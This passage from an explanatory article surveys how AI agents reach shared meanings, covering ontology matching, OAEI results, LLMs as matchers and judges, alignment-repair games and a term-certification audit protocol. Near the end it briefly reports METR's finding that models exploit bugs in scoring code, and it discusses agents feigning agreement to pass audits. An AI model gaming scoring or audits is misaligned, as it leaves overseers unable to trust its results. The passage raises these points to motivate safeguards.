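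Even a similarity score of 0.99 counts as indeterminate without an accepted mapping. An accepted mapping must state which versions it covers, in which direction it works and under what conditions. The receiver must not resolve an ambiguous term by guessing its meaning from its label.

The new version also now claims determinism only for declared identifiers, versions, constraints and accepted mappings, and it explicitly does not claim to interpret free text automatically. It is still an individual draft, due to expire on 22 April 2027, and its examples include no tests of working software.

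These rules would catch an envelope that tied "LLM" to a law degree if the task allowed only computing terms. They would not catch two agents that cite the same identifier for "high-risk" but apply different thresholds, unless the definition included a threshold that software could check. The receiver also has to decide whose mappings to trust, because a valid signature shows who issued a mapping and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is correct.

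### Can capable models do without a semantic layer?

Critics often reply that language models have made such proposals unnecessary. A model can usually tell that "LLM" in a technical document does not mean a law degree, and it can read a definition written in plain English. If context makes the meaning clear, a formal ontology adds work for little benefit.

Fleming and colleagues found some evidence on both sides. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma, a weaker open model, on about 2,000 general-knowledge questions and 330 flight-booking requests, some of them ambiguous. The model had to guess in one condition, could choose to ask a clarifying question in another, and in a third checked the request against a schema, where any unresolved field triggered a question. The table shows the percentage of correct results for Claude Sonnet.

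| Method | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Ambiguous bookings | Clear bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 35 | 69 | 0 | 23 |
| Choose whether to ask | 44 | 73 | 67 | 33 |
| Check against a schema | 52 | 69 | 72 | 66 |

The schema helped most when a request left something out. On clear questions, it was no better than guessing, and the model did slightly better when it could choose whether to ask.

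When Claude Sonnet could choose whether to ask for clarification, it averaged 1.10 model calls per ambiguous question. Each clarifying question required at least one extra call, so it asked for clarification on at most a tenth of the ambiguous questions. Gemma asked somewhat more often, averaging 1.31 calls, but gained only three percentage points over guessing. Models often seem to stop once they find one plausible reading.

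Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible meanings from the schema but kept the rest of the procedure. On a sample of 300 questions, Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51 to 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent it achieved by guessing. On ambiguous bookings, accuracy stayed at 72 per cent. The model could notice without the list that a customer had not named an airline, but it needed the list to see that a question that looked complete had several meanings. The "high-risk" request is more like the ambiguous questions than the bookings, because nothing in it looks incomplete.

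The experiment makes a schema look easier to use than it would be in practice. The list of readings came from the dataset's annotations, but a company would have to write and maintain its own, and that kind of work discouraged people from using ontologies. A simulated partner also answered every clarifying question correctly. Fleming and colleagues ran each test only once, and more capable models may recognise more of the ambiguities without help.

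But a more capable agent still can't recover information it never receives. When Claude Sonnet guessed, it got none of the ambiguous bookings right, because the request didn't specify which airline the customer wanted. Similarly, a better execution agent might know every common use of "high-risk" and still lack access to the compliance department's threshold.

A language model's skill at inference can also hide faults. Yuan and colleagues describe a field for user numbers that silently changes from an integer to text. A model may reinterpret the value, leaving engineers to look for the cause much later. They also warn that models can confuse performatives, for instance by treating a proposal as a statement of fact. KQML and FIPA-ACL made that distinction explicit in every message.

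The October draft distinguishes descriptive text from values that affect a decision, which suggests a reasonable compromise. Agents can discuss most of a task in ordinary language but use fixed identifiers, units and constraints where a different reading would change what they do. For the "high-risk" request, the policy agent could send its threshold with the instruction. Language models make such definitions easier to write, but the agents would still need to compare their decisions on actual cases to find out whether they apply the definition the same way.

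## How are two ontologies matched, and how well does it work?

Two agents with different ontologies need a mapping before one can use the other's terms. A mapping is a set of correspondences, each marking a concept in one ontology as equivalent to, broader than or narrower than a concept in the other. Programs called matchers generate candidate correspondences automatically. Their designs differ, but an invented example can show the usual steps.

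### Matching two Medicare taxonomies

An insurance broker's agent and a hospital's billing agent both sort patients by Medicare coverage. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The government pays the hospital under Original Medicare, while a private insurer runs the plan and pays under Medicare Advantage. Advantage plans include HMOs, which generally cover only doctors in the plan's network, and PPOs, which also cover other doctors at a higher price.

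The broker's taxonomy has three levels:

- Medicare
  - Original Medicare
  - Medicare Advantage
    - Advantage HMO
    - Advantage PPO

The hospital's has two:

- Medicare
  - Traditional Medicare
  - Medicare HMO
  - Medicare PPO

Suppose that both hold records for the same 100 patients, with 60 in Original Medicare, 25 in HMOs and 15 in PPOs.

The matcher first retrieves candidates for each concept. It could check all 20 pairs here, but matching 2,744 concepts of mouse anatomy with 3,304 of human anatomy would take about nine million comparisons. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a matcher that converts each concept's names into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each concept, it keeps the 20 nearest candidates for a quick comparison of names and sends only the nearest five to a language model.

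The matcher then compares each pair of candidates. A simple way to compare names is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. "Medicare Advantage" and "Medicare" score 1/2, while "Original Medicare" and "Traditional Medicare" score only 1/3, even though they mean the same thing. To compare structure, the matcher can calculate the same ratio for the two concepts' children, counting children as shared if it has already paired them. To compare instances, it can look at the patients filed under each concept. The table shows the average of whichever measures apply.

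| Broker's concept | Hospital's concept | Names | Children | Patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Medicare | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Original Medicare | Traditional Medicare | 0.33 | none | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Medicare Advantage | Medicare | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Advantage HMO | Medicare HMO | 0.33 | none | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Advantage PPO | Medicare PPO | 0.33 | none | 1.00 | 0.67 |

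This matcher pairs each of the broker's concepts with the highest-scoring hospital concept and declares the two equivalent if they score at least 0.5. It accepts all five pairs, but the third is wrong, partly because of the structural comparison. HMOs and PPOs sit directly below "Medicare" in the hospital's taxonomy, so the hospital's "Medicare" looks more like the broker's "Medicare Advantage" than the broker's "Medicare".

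Merging the two concepts removes a distinction that the billing agent needs. When the broker's agent reports a new patient as "Medicare Advantage", the hospital's agent stores "Medicare" and can't tell whether to bill the government or an insurer. In the other direction, a program could translate the hospital's "Medicare" as "Medicare Advantage", which is false for 60 of the 100 patients.

The last step, logical repair, can catch this mistake. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, or OAEI (2025), tests mappings against two principles. The conservativity principle is that a mapping should not create new relations between concepts within either original ontology. This mapping equates both the broker's "Medicare" and its "Medicare Advantage" with the hospital's "Medicare", so the broker's two concepts become equal to each other, and Original Medicare becomes a kind of Advantage plan.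 The consistency principle is that a mapping should not make it impossible for a concept to have members. If no plan in the broker's ontology can be both Original and Advantage, the mapping breaks this principle too, because Original Medicare can have no members.

A repair program might delete the lower-scoring of the two conflicting correspondences, which in this case is the incorrect one. A better repair would change it to "Medicare Advantage is narrower than Medicare", so that the billing agent could at least detect that the translation lost information. The exact translation of "Medicare Advantage" is "Medicare HMO or Medicare PPO", but a matcher that only pairs single concepts can't express it. OAEI also warns that repair can go wrong, because a relation flagged under the conservativity principle may be true even though neither ontology implied it before.

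### Precision, recall and F-measure

Evaluators score a matcher's mapping M against a reference mapping R that they treat as correct:

Precision = |M ∩ R| / |M|

Recall = |M ∩ R| / |R|

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of proposed correspondences that are correct, and recall is the share of correct correspondences that the matcher proposed. F, the harmonic mean of the two, is low if either is low.

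Suppose the reference for the Medicare example contains the four correct equivalences and the statement that "Medicare Advantage" is narrower than "Medicare". The matcher proposed five correspondences, and four were correct.

| Mapping | Reference | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | All five correspondences | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After deleting the wrong equivalence | All five correspondences | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
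| After deleting the wrong equivalence | Only the four equivalences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mapping in the last row gets a perfect score even though it provides no translation for "Medicare Advantage".

### Results from the 2025 evaluation

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run public comparisons of matchers since 2004. "Alignment" is the technical literature's word for a mapping. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems and 12 tracks, each a set of matching tasks in one area.

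The table shows the best F in three tracks, next to the score of LogMapLt, a fast program that does little more than compare names. The biomedical track has five tasks, and the figures are for systems that received no sample answers.

| Task | Best system | Best F | LogMapLt's F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, mouse and human | Matcha | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Conference organisation | ALIN | 0.65 | 0.56 |
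| Biomedical: diseases, NCIT and DOID | LogMap-Bio | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Biomedical: diseases, OMIM and ORDO | LogMap-Bio | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Biomedical: body parts | BERTMap | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Biomedical: drugs | LogMap-LLM | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Biomedical: tumours | LogMap-LLM | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Anatomy is the easiest of these tasks, partly because people had already harmonised the two ontologies by hand. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) notes that, as a result, many correspondences can be found by comparing spellings. A program that matches only identical names, ignoring differences such as capital letters, had a recall of 0.62 with almost perfect precision. On the correspondences that such a program misses, Matcha had a recall of 0.82 and LogMap, a long-established matcher, had 0.60.

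The conference track matches seven ontologies in pairs, for a total of 21 tasks. ALIN had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.68, so more than a third of its correspondences were wrong and it missed nearly a third of those in the reference. LogMap's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was almost the same at 0.64, but its mappings were more logically sound. Seven of ALIN's 21 mappings left some concept with no possible members, while none of LogMap's did. In anatomy, Matcha, Agent-OM and ALIN had the three highest scores, and all three produced mappings with this fault. An engineer therefore can't tell from the F-score ranking whether a program could safely reason with the merged ontologies.

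No system was best on all the biomedical tasks. *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) ranks LogMap-Bio first on average and LogMapLLM second, with mean F-measures of about 0.76 and 0.75. LogMap-Bio, which uses no language model, looks for other biomedical ontologies to use as intermediaries. If two concepts both match a third concept in an intermediary, they probably match each other.

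Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues say that existing methods for matching concepts have plateaued, though ALIN's F-measure on the anatomy track rose from 0.85 to 0.91 in a year. The 2025 report is the latest full account, since OAEI (2026) scheduled the results of its next campaign for 30 September 2026 and the final papers for November.

In the pharmacogenomics track, each item to match is a relation between drugs, genetic factors and effects on the patient, for example that people with a certain version of the gene CYP2D6 do not get the expected effect from codeine. The items have no names, so a matcher has to compare their parts. No team entered the track, so the organisers ran eight programs themselves. The four versions of LogMap produced no correspondences between these relations, although some versions matched individual drugs or genes. When the organisers gave the relations names, every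 version of LogMap could match them, but changing a relation's parts then made no difference to the result. Matcha ran out of memory on the full tasks but matched some pairs of unnamed relations in small tests.

Agents will often need to match relations between several things, such as "refund owed to a customer for a late delivery". Two companies may each store this relation without giving it a name that a program could compare.

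### Language models as judges

Developers have used language models either to judge only the doubtful correspondences or to run most of the matching process. The first approach is cheaper. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) presents LogMapLLM, in which a language model decides the pairs that LogMap sets aside as uncertain. In one example, the model is given "alveolus epithelium", a kind of lung epithelium in one ontology, and "Alveolar_Epithelium", a kind of epithelium in the other. It must then say whether they mean the same thing, answering true or false.

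In the anatomy task, LogMap flagged 259 pairs as uncertain, of which 165 were correct. Without a language model, LogMap accepted all 259. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the main test, accepted 95 per cent of the correct pairs and rejected 74 per cent of the wrong ones. This raised precision from 0.915 to 0.963 and lowered recall from 0.848 to 0.842, so F rose from 0.880 to 0.898. Across nine anatomical and biomedical tasks, average F rose from 0.737 to 0.749, though it fell on two of them. The larger fall, from 0.710 to 0.694, was on a task where the model rejected more than half of the correct pairs it was given.

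A thousand questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost two or three cents, so judging the anatomy pairs cost less than one cent. In most tasks, LogMap did about as well with the model as with a simulated expert who answers a fifth of the questions wrongly. Lushnei and colleagues did not compare the model with real experts. They checked whether the models had memorised the public answers by asking about pairs using only the concepts' identifiers. The models' answers were almost useless, which makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

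A better judge could not improve LogMap's results by much. In another OAEI test, a program answered LogMap's questions from the reference mapping. These perfect answers raised its F-score on the anatomy task only from 0.88 to 0.91, and recall stayed at 0.85, because LogMap uses the answers only to filter its candidates, not to find correspondences it missed.

### Language models as full matchers

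*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model a larger role. Agent-OM collects each concept's name, description and place in the hierarchy, ranks candidate matches on each of the three, and combines the rankings. A language model then checks the top candidates, and the system repeats the match in the opposite direction to reduce invented answers.

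With GPT-4o, Agent-OM came second in the anatomy track, with an F-score of 0.92, and fourth in the conference track, with 0.61. Its average on a track of archaeology tasks in four languages was the best of any system, but only 0.33. It was also the first system in the archaeology track to produce any correspondences between French and Italian terms.

Qiang and colleagues found GPT-4o too expensive for the large biomedical ontologies and used Llama 3 8B, a small free model, instead. With that model, Agent-OM scored 0.21 on the tumour task, where LogMapLt scored 0.67 mostly by comparing names. Qiang and colleagues also report that the small model may treat "A is a kind of B" and "B is a kind of A" as contradictory, when together they mean that A and B are equivalent. The team ran each test once and did not report running times.

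AgentMap also looks for broader concepts, which the Medicare example requires. Given "Medicare Advantage", it would first query a language model for an equivalent among the hospital's concepts. If the model returned one, a second query would compare it with its closest parent and child, in case either fits better. If the model returned no equivalent, AgentMap would query it for the nearest broader concept, which is "Medicare". In a larger ontology, AgentMap can search up to two levels above its first candidates if none of them is broad enough. Every concept takes at least two queries, while LogMapLLM only queries the model about doubtful pairs.

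Using GPT-4.1 mini on four pairs of medical and food ontologies, AgentMap found the right equivalent for 75 to 98 per cent of the concepts that had one. For concepts that had only a broader counterpart, it gave the right answer for 17 to 51 per cent. In matching body parts, it got 35 per cent of this second group right, which fell to 15 per cent when Song and colleagues stopped it from climbing the hierarchy.

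Song and colleagues built the second test by deleting a concept's known equivalent from the target ontology and counting the equivalent's parent as the only correct answer. No expert checked whether another remaining concept was an equally good answer, so the scores could understate the system's ability. The gap is still large, and telling AgentMap in advance that no equivalent existed raised its accuracy only to between 28 and 56 per cent.

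Models also have trouble when two ontologies disagree about very general categories. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) reports a test on defence ontologies in which a model had to choose a counterpart or answer that none existed. Two versions of an open model got six and seven of the 12 questions right. The test is too small to rank them, but they made similar mistakes. For example, both missed a match that depended on treating an object's whole life as something that unfolds over time, like a process. This is a problem for Guarino's proposal to relate specialised ontologies through a shared set of general concepts, because this model did badly on such concepts.

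### What a high score proves

A high F shows that a matcher agrees with a reference mapping, but the reference itself depends partly on people's judgements. OAEI asked a group of people whether they agreed with the correspondences in one of its conference references, and almost nobody agreed with some of them. After the organisers dropped every correspondence that fewer than half of the group accepted, ALIN's recall rose from 0.70 to 0.81, although its mapping of the ontologies was no better. The group could not add correspondences, and Qiang and colleagues complain that some references omit correct ones. If a matcher finds one of these, it is counted as an error and lowers the matcher's precision.

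Most of the tracks also count only equivalences, which are easier to find than other relations. In 2025, OAEI added a track for other relations, which includes industrial product catalogues. In one pair of catalogues, only 255 of about 19,600 reference correspondences are equivalences, and most of the rest are partial overlaps. The best average F on the catalogues was 9 per cent, or 13 per cent when partly correct relations earned credit. Correspondences that involve combinations, such as "HMO or PPO", are harder still. For one set of conference ontologies, only Matcha proposed any, and none were correct.

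F also gives every correspondence the same weight, regardless of what it affects. In the repaired Medicare mapping, the one missing correspondence lowers F by 0.11. But if the broker recorded only "Medicare Advantage" without the type of plan, the hospital would be unable to classify 40 of the 100 patients.

Even a correct correspondence does not guarantee that two agents make the same decisions. "Advantage HMO" and "Medicare HMO" cover the same 25 patients, but one agent may require a referral before a patient sees a specialist while the other does not. In the "high-risk" example, a matcher that compares names would give the two agents' terms a perfect score, while one that compares the flagged cases would find an overlap of only 0.13.

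## How can agents test and repair their agreement on words?

A matcher compares two ontologies before the agents that use them have worked together. Once agents exchange messages, they can also ask each other what a term means, and a failed exchange may show which correspondence was wrong.

### Asking and arguing

*Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* (Bailin and Truszkowski, 2002) presents a protocol for agents that have different builders and meet while searching for information. In its scenario, a scientist wants research on how global warming interacts with industry, and the scientist's agent queries the agents of several scientific archives.

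Messages in this protocol are lists of keywords. The receiving agent first looks for each keyword in its own ontology. If a keyword is missing, the agent looks up synonyms in WordNet, a public dictionary database, and checks whether it knows any of them. WordNet may list several senses of a word, so the agent sends its interpretation back for the sender to confirm. If no synonym helps, the agent requests a clarification, and the sender replies with its own synonyms, narrower terms, a slightly broader term or a definition in formal logic. The two continue until the receiver understands enough to proceed. The receiver can then add the term to its ontology so it doesn't have to ask again.

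Like FIPA's "not-understood" message, these steps help only with words the receiver doesn't have, so they would not expose the gap over "high-risk". A later check in the protocol might help. When an archive returns documents, the scientist's agent scores their keywords for relevance and asks the archive to explain any document that scores too low. This could expose 260 surplus cases but not 260 missing ones.

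Bailin and Truszkowski demonstrated the protocol with stand-ins for a NASA directory and an archive of the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA. They reported no figures for how often the agents reached a correct understanding. They also left open what an agent should do when a new definition contradicts one it already holds, and let the term keep both meanings for the time being. In ANEMONE, a later system by van Diggelen and colleagues (2007), agents exchange definitions only when they detect that communication isn't working, and they build a shared ontology no larger than they need.

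Agents that have a candidate mapping can argue about its individual correspondences. In the Medicare example, the matcher wrongly equated the broker's "Medicare Advantage" with the hospital's "Medicare". The hospital's agent could defend this match by noting that both concepts sit directly above an HMO and a PPO plan. The broker's agent could object that the hospital's "Medicare" includes 60 patients who are not in Advantage plans. The agents keep a correspondence only if its defender can answer the objections, so they need a rule for which reasons outweigh others. For example, they might trust patient records over the shape of a hierarchy. If neither agent knows of a counterexample, they may agree on a false correspondence.

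Euzenat (2017), in *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation*, cites work by Payne and Tamma on how agents negotiate over correspondences when their knowledge is unequal and incomplete. His own, simpler agents neither argue nor explain, and they change a correspondence only after it has caused an error.

### Learning from failed exchanges

The agents play a game that Euzenat introduced in *First experiments in cultural alignment repair* (2014). Every object in their world is black or white, a triangle or a square, and small or large. Each agent's ontology leaves out one of these features. Agent A sorts objects by colour and then size, while agent B sorts them by size and then shape. They start with random correspondences, one of which equates B's "small" with A's "black".

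In one round, A picks a small white triangle and asks B for its class. B answers "small triangle". A has a correspondence for "small", so it translates the answer as "black". But A itself classifies the object as white, and the round fails. A then repairs the mapping in one of three ways:

- "Delete" removes the correspondence.
- "Replace" swaps it for the weaker claim that everything black is small. The white triangle does not refute this claim, though a large black square could do so in a later round.
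- "Add" makes the same replacement and also states that everything small belongs to the class one level above "black". In this case that is A's class of all objects, so the new claim is true but useless.

If A had picked a small black triangle, the round would have succeeded and the false correspondence would have survived.

The table shows Euzenat's 2017 results for four agents after 10,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs. The last row is for a repair program that removes logical contradictions from the random mappings without playing the game.

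| Mappings | Correspondences | Successful rounds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 54 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| After "delete" | 6 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| After "replace" | 11 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| After "add" | 33 | 98% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| After LogMap's logical repair | 29 | 51% | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Precision and recall here cover everything a mapping implies, not only what it lists. This probably explains the high initial recall, since contradictory statements imply almost anything.

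The "delete" agents succeed 99 per cent of the time because their mappings contain almost nothing that could be wrong. Each of the six mappings between the four agents now states only that one agent's class of all objects equals the other's. A round counts as a success even if the translated class is broader than the right one, so an agent that translates every answer as "some object" never fails. Agents that learn only from failure have no reason to recover the detail they deleted.

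LogMap's repair, by contrast, leaves no contradictions, but nearly half of the rounds still fail because a mapping can be consistent but false. Euzenat cautions that the methods use different information. LogMap's repair program uses all the ontologies but no objects, while each agent can examine objects but only its own ontology.

After repair with "add", a fifth of what the mappings imply is still false, although the agents hardly ever fail. Euzenat traces this to errors that no round can expose. An agent uses the most specific correspondence that applies, so a false general one causes no failures if correct, more specific ones cover every case where it would give a wrong answer. He compares this to believing that all birds fly unless they are emus. To expose such errors, he had agents use the most specific correspondence only 80 per cent of the time and a more general one otherwise. Precision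 then rose to 1.00 for every repair method, but recall for "add" fell to 0.23.

Agents can recover some recall by guessing. In another variant, an agent that deletes a correspondence without having a replacement tries a random new one and remembers which guesses have failed. Without that memory, the agents kept replacing wrong correspondences with other wrong ones. With both guessing and memory, "add" kept its perfect precision and reached a recall of 0.45. A more elaborate repair method reached 0.71, but that figure may be too low, because the bibliography of Euzenat's research group, mOeX (2024), notes that a software error made this method look worse than it was.

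Reaching agreement this way takes many rounds. In the 2014 experiments, three agents settled on a stable mapping within 300 rounds, four needed 1,670 and five needed 5,400, while six had not finished after 10,000. Each extra agent also brought an extra feature and larger ontologies, so the number of agents is not the only cause of the slowdown. *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (2023) criticises some of these methods for requiring more communication than people could support. Agents can learn faster if they draw more conclusions from each exchange. In *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (2017), Chocron and Schorlemmer gave agents poor mappings to repair, with precision and recall of 0.2. Agents that reasoned about their interactions did much better than those with a simpler strategy.

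### Certifying a term before use

Schoenegger and colleagues propose a protocol that tests each term before agents use it on real cases. A bank, for example, would not want its agents to learn what "high-risk" means through hundreds of mistakes on those cases. The protocol treats a term's meaning as the pattern of cases in which an agent would agree that the term applies, an idea from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

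An auditor shows both agents the same events, such as case files, each with a public identifier. For each event, each agent gives a verdict of assent, dissent or neutral on whether the term being tested applies. The verdicts go into a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, so an outsider can later recalculate the result.

For each term, the auditor counts three things:

- n is the number of events on which at least one agent gave a verdict other than neutral.
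- k is the number on which both did.
- c is the number on which one agent assented and the other dissented, which the protocol calls a contradiction.

The observed contradiction rate is p̂ = c/k, and the coverage is k/n. A low rate in a small sample could be luck, so the protocol calculates a cautious estimate of the true rate, the Wilson upper bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

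Here z depends on the required confidence and is about 1.645 for 95 per cent. The protocol certifies the term if u is at most a threshold τ and the coverage is at least a set minimum, called the coverage floor.

Suppose the threshold is 0.06 and the agents contradict each other twice in 100 comparisons. Then p̂ is 0.02, and the formula gives

u = (0.020 + 0.0135 + 0.0267) / 1.027 ≈ 0.059

The term passes. One contradiction in 50 comparisons is the same observed rate, but the bound is about 0.085, so the term fails. Even with no contradictions, a term needs at least 43 comparisons to pass at this threshold and at least 133 at 0.02, the strictest threshold that Schoenegger and colleagues suggest for safety-critical work. A rarely used term may therefore fail only because the agents have too few cases to compare.

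"High-risk" would fail by a wide margin if both agents gave a clear verdict on every case. They differ on 26 per cent of cases, so an audit of 100 would find about 26 contradictions and give a bound of 0.34. But suppose the execution agent answers "neutral" for the 260 cases that are concerning but not severe. Neutral verdicts never count as contradictions, and the two agents agree on the other 740 cases, so the audit would find none. Coverage would be 0.74, far above the floor of 0.10 that Schoenegger and colleagues use in their simulations. The protocol would certify "high-risk", and if the execution agent does not flag cases it is neutral about, the policy agent would still get its list of 40. A higher coverage floor would help, as would counting a neutral verdict and a decided one as a contradiction when they lead to different actions.

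The certified terms form a core vocabulary. The agents may use only these terms for any decision on which they must agree, but they can use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages.

Certificates go out of date when an engineer updates a model or the cases change. The protocol therefore repeats the test at intervals on recent events and removes any term that no longer passes. Schoenegger and colleagues call this recertification. They also outline a way to restore an excluded term, called renegotiation. The agent that has given more decided verdicts on the term sets its meaning, the other agent adopts it, and the auditor tests the term again on new events. They describe renegotiation as a sketch, and it takes no account of the principal. In the earlier example, adopting the policy agent's reading of "high-risk" moved the system further from what the compliance department wanted.

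### What the tests found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents that applied six colour terms to 1,000 events, using 400 to run the audit and 600 to measure the result. The threshold was 0.05. To imitate the variability of real models, the simulation turned 5 per cent of verdicts neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the rest. In the table, disagreement means the rate of contradictions.

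| Agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical apart from noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Randomly different | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

In the third row, 95 of the 100 runs certified no terms. That is the right outcome for agents with unrelated meanings, but it leaves them no terms they may use for joint decisions. The 1.8 per cent can only come from the other five runs, which must have certified about four terms each to produce an average of 0.2. The random policies in those runs were probably alike by chance. The paper's headline claim of a reduction of up to 96 per cent therefore comes from the few pairs that barely needed the protocol.

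A cautious protocol can reject terms that the agents already agree on. In the first row, the agents had identical policies, but the protocol rejected more than two of their six terms on average. Noise alone produces about two contradictions in 100 comparisons, which is enough for a term to fail at a threshold of 0.05.

Another simulation changed one agent's use of a term partway through. When the agents kept using the old core, disagreement on its terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. An engineer who watched only the average might not have reacted, because it was still under 5 per cent. Recertification, which tests each term separately, found the one that had drifted. Disagreement returned to about 2 per cent, while the core shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation then expanded the core to 4.0 terms.

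The only test on language models was small. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to moderate online content. Each copy learned from 150 examples, with different label distributions to make the two diverge. Of the six terms tested, the protocol certified "benign", which had no contradictions, and "sensitive", which had a contradiction rate of 2 per cent. It rejected "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate". On 50 new events, the copies disagreed 2.6 per cent of the time across the two certified terms, compared with 5.3 per cent across all six.

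Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6 per cent amounts to one or two contradictions. One more or one fewer would change the result considerably, so the test is weak evidence that the protocol halves disagreement in general. It also matters which terms survive, because two moderators that can't rely on each other's use of "harmful" or "spam" would have trouble doing their job, however well they agree on "benign". An engineer might get more from the audit by reading the cases behind the rejected terms and retraining one of the models.

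### How strong is the guarantee?

The protocol's central theorem states that a certified term's true contradiction rate is no higher than the threshold, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is slightly too strong, because the Wilson bound is an approximation. For two contradictions in 100 comparisons, Wilson's formula gives a bound of 0.059, but an exact calculation gives about 0.062, so the term that passed at a threshold of 0.06 would fail. The "sensitive" certificate was also close to its threshold and might have failed an exact test. The error is usually small. With 52 comparisons, the fewest that can pass at a threshold of 0.05, a term with a true rate of 5 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of certification instead of 5. Using the exact formula avoids the problem, but at this threshold it requires at least 59 comparisons without a contradiction.

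The 95 per cent also applies to each term separately. If six terms all have true rates just above the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is about 26 per cent. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would raise the minimum number of comparisons per term from 52 to 109.

The share of certified terms that are sound depends on which terms the agents started with, so it can be lower than 95 per cent. Suppose they test 1,000 terms, of which 100 have almost perfect agreement and 900 have slightly more disagreement than the threshold allows. About 45 of the 900 would pass by luck and would make up nearly a third of the certified vocabulary. The harm is limited because terms far above the threshold almost never pass, so most of the unsound terms that do pass would be only slightly worse than promised.

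Unrepresentative events are a more serious problem. Suppose the auditor draws 100 cases from a quiet month, and only one is concerning but not severe, the kind of case the two agents judge differently. The auditor finds one contradiction and the bound is 0.044, so the term passes at a threshold of 0.05. If such cases later rise to 26 per cent of the total, the contradiction rate will rise to 26 per cent too. The auditor could include more borderline cases to expose the difference, but the measured rate would then no longer estimate how often the agents disagree in ordinary work.

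Certifying individual words does not guarantee agreement on the compounds and decisions that use them. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents could pass on "high" and on "risk" but still differ on "high-risk". The auditor can test that compound separately, but a language has too many compounds to test them all. The guarantee also covers each term only separately, so disagreements can add up when a decision depends on several terms. If a decision depends on ten certified terms, each with up to 5 per cent disagreement, the agents could differ on as many as half of the cases.

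Agents can instead check agreement on each decision as it arises. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), software extracts a structured record from each agent's text, including its verdict, confidence and evidence. The agents then commit to a shared position or abort. They can also commit to a verdict alone, with an explicit note in the record that they reached no combined position beyond it. The agents don't have to certify every compound in advance, but they must repeat this process for every decision.

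The protocol also depends on honest verdicts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest auditing at random times and holding back some test events if agents become able to feign agreement. METR found that models exploit bugs in scoring code even though they know users don't want this, which is a reason to take these precautions now. But an agent may pass the audit honestly and still disregard its instructions, because the audit tests how it applies the word, not what it does afterwards.

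*PCM* (2026), a protocol for verifying messages between agents, treats a claim as proven only if someone other than the agent making it wrote the supporting records. In its benchmark, all 72 claims that rested on an agent's own report remained unproven. This rule works for claims about actions that leave a trace elsewhere, such as contacting a server. No outside record can show that a case falls under an agent's concept of "high-risk". The agent's later actions do leave records, however, so an auditor could compare its verdicts in the ledger with the cases it then flagged.

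## Do agents that invent their own signals come to share meanings?

The methods so far start with words that agents already have, but researchers have also let agents start with none and build up signals by working together. These signals have no earlier meaning for the agents to disagree about, so they might seem to avoid semantic gaps.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that a convention does not require an agreement. It can arise wherever people care little about which option they choose as long as their choices fit together, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. He was replying to an old objection that words could not have first got their meanings by convention, because conventions are agreements and people would have needed a language to make the first one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell, who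 could hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow.

### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis turned this idea into a game. Skyrms (2008) describes its simplest form in *Signals*. Suppose a bank's case is equally likely to be severe or routine. The sender reads the file and sends signal 1 or signal 2. The receiver sees only the signal and either freezes the account or leaves it open. Both agents score 1 if the receiver freezes the account in a severe case or leaves it open in a routine one, and 0 otherwise.

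The table shows their average score for each combination of strategies, following the payoffs in Huttegger (2007), *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*.

| Sender's strategy | Receiver freezes on 1 | Receiver freezes on 2 | Receiver ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for severe, 2 for routine | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 2 for severe, 1 for routine | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Same signal for every case | ½ | ½ | ½ |

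Two combinations are perfect, and Lewis called them signalling systems. Both are stable, because an agent that abandoned either one on its own would lower its score, and nothing in the game favours one over the other.

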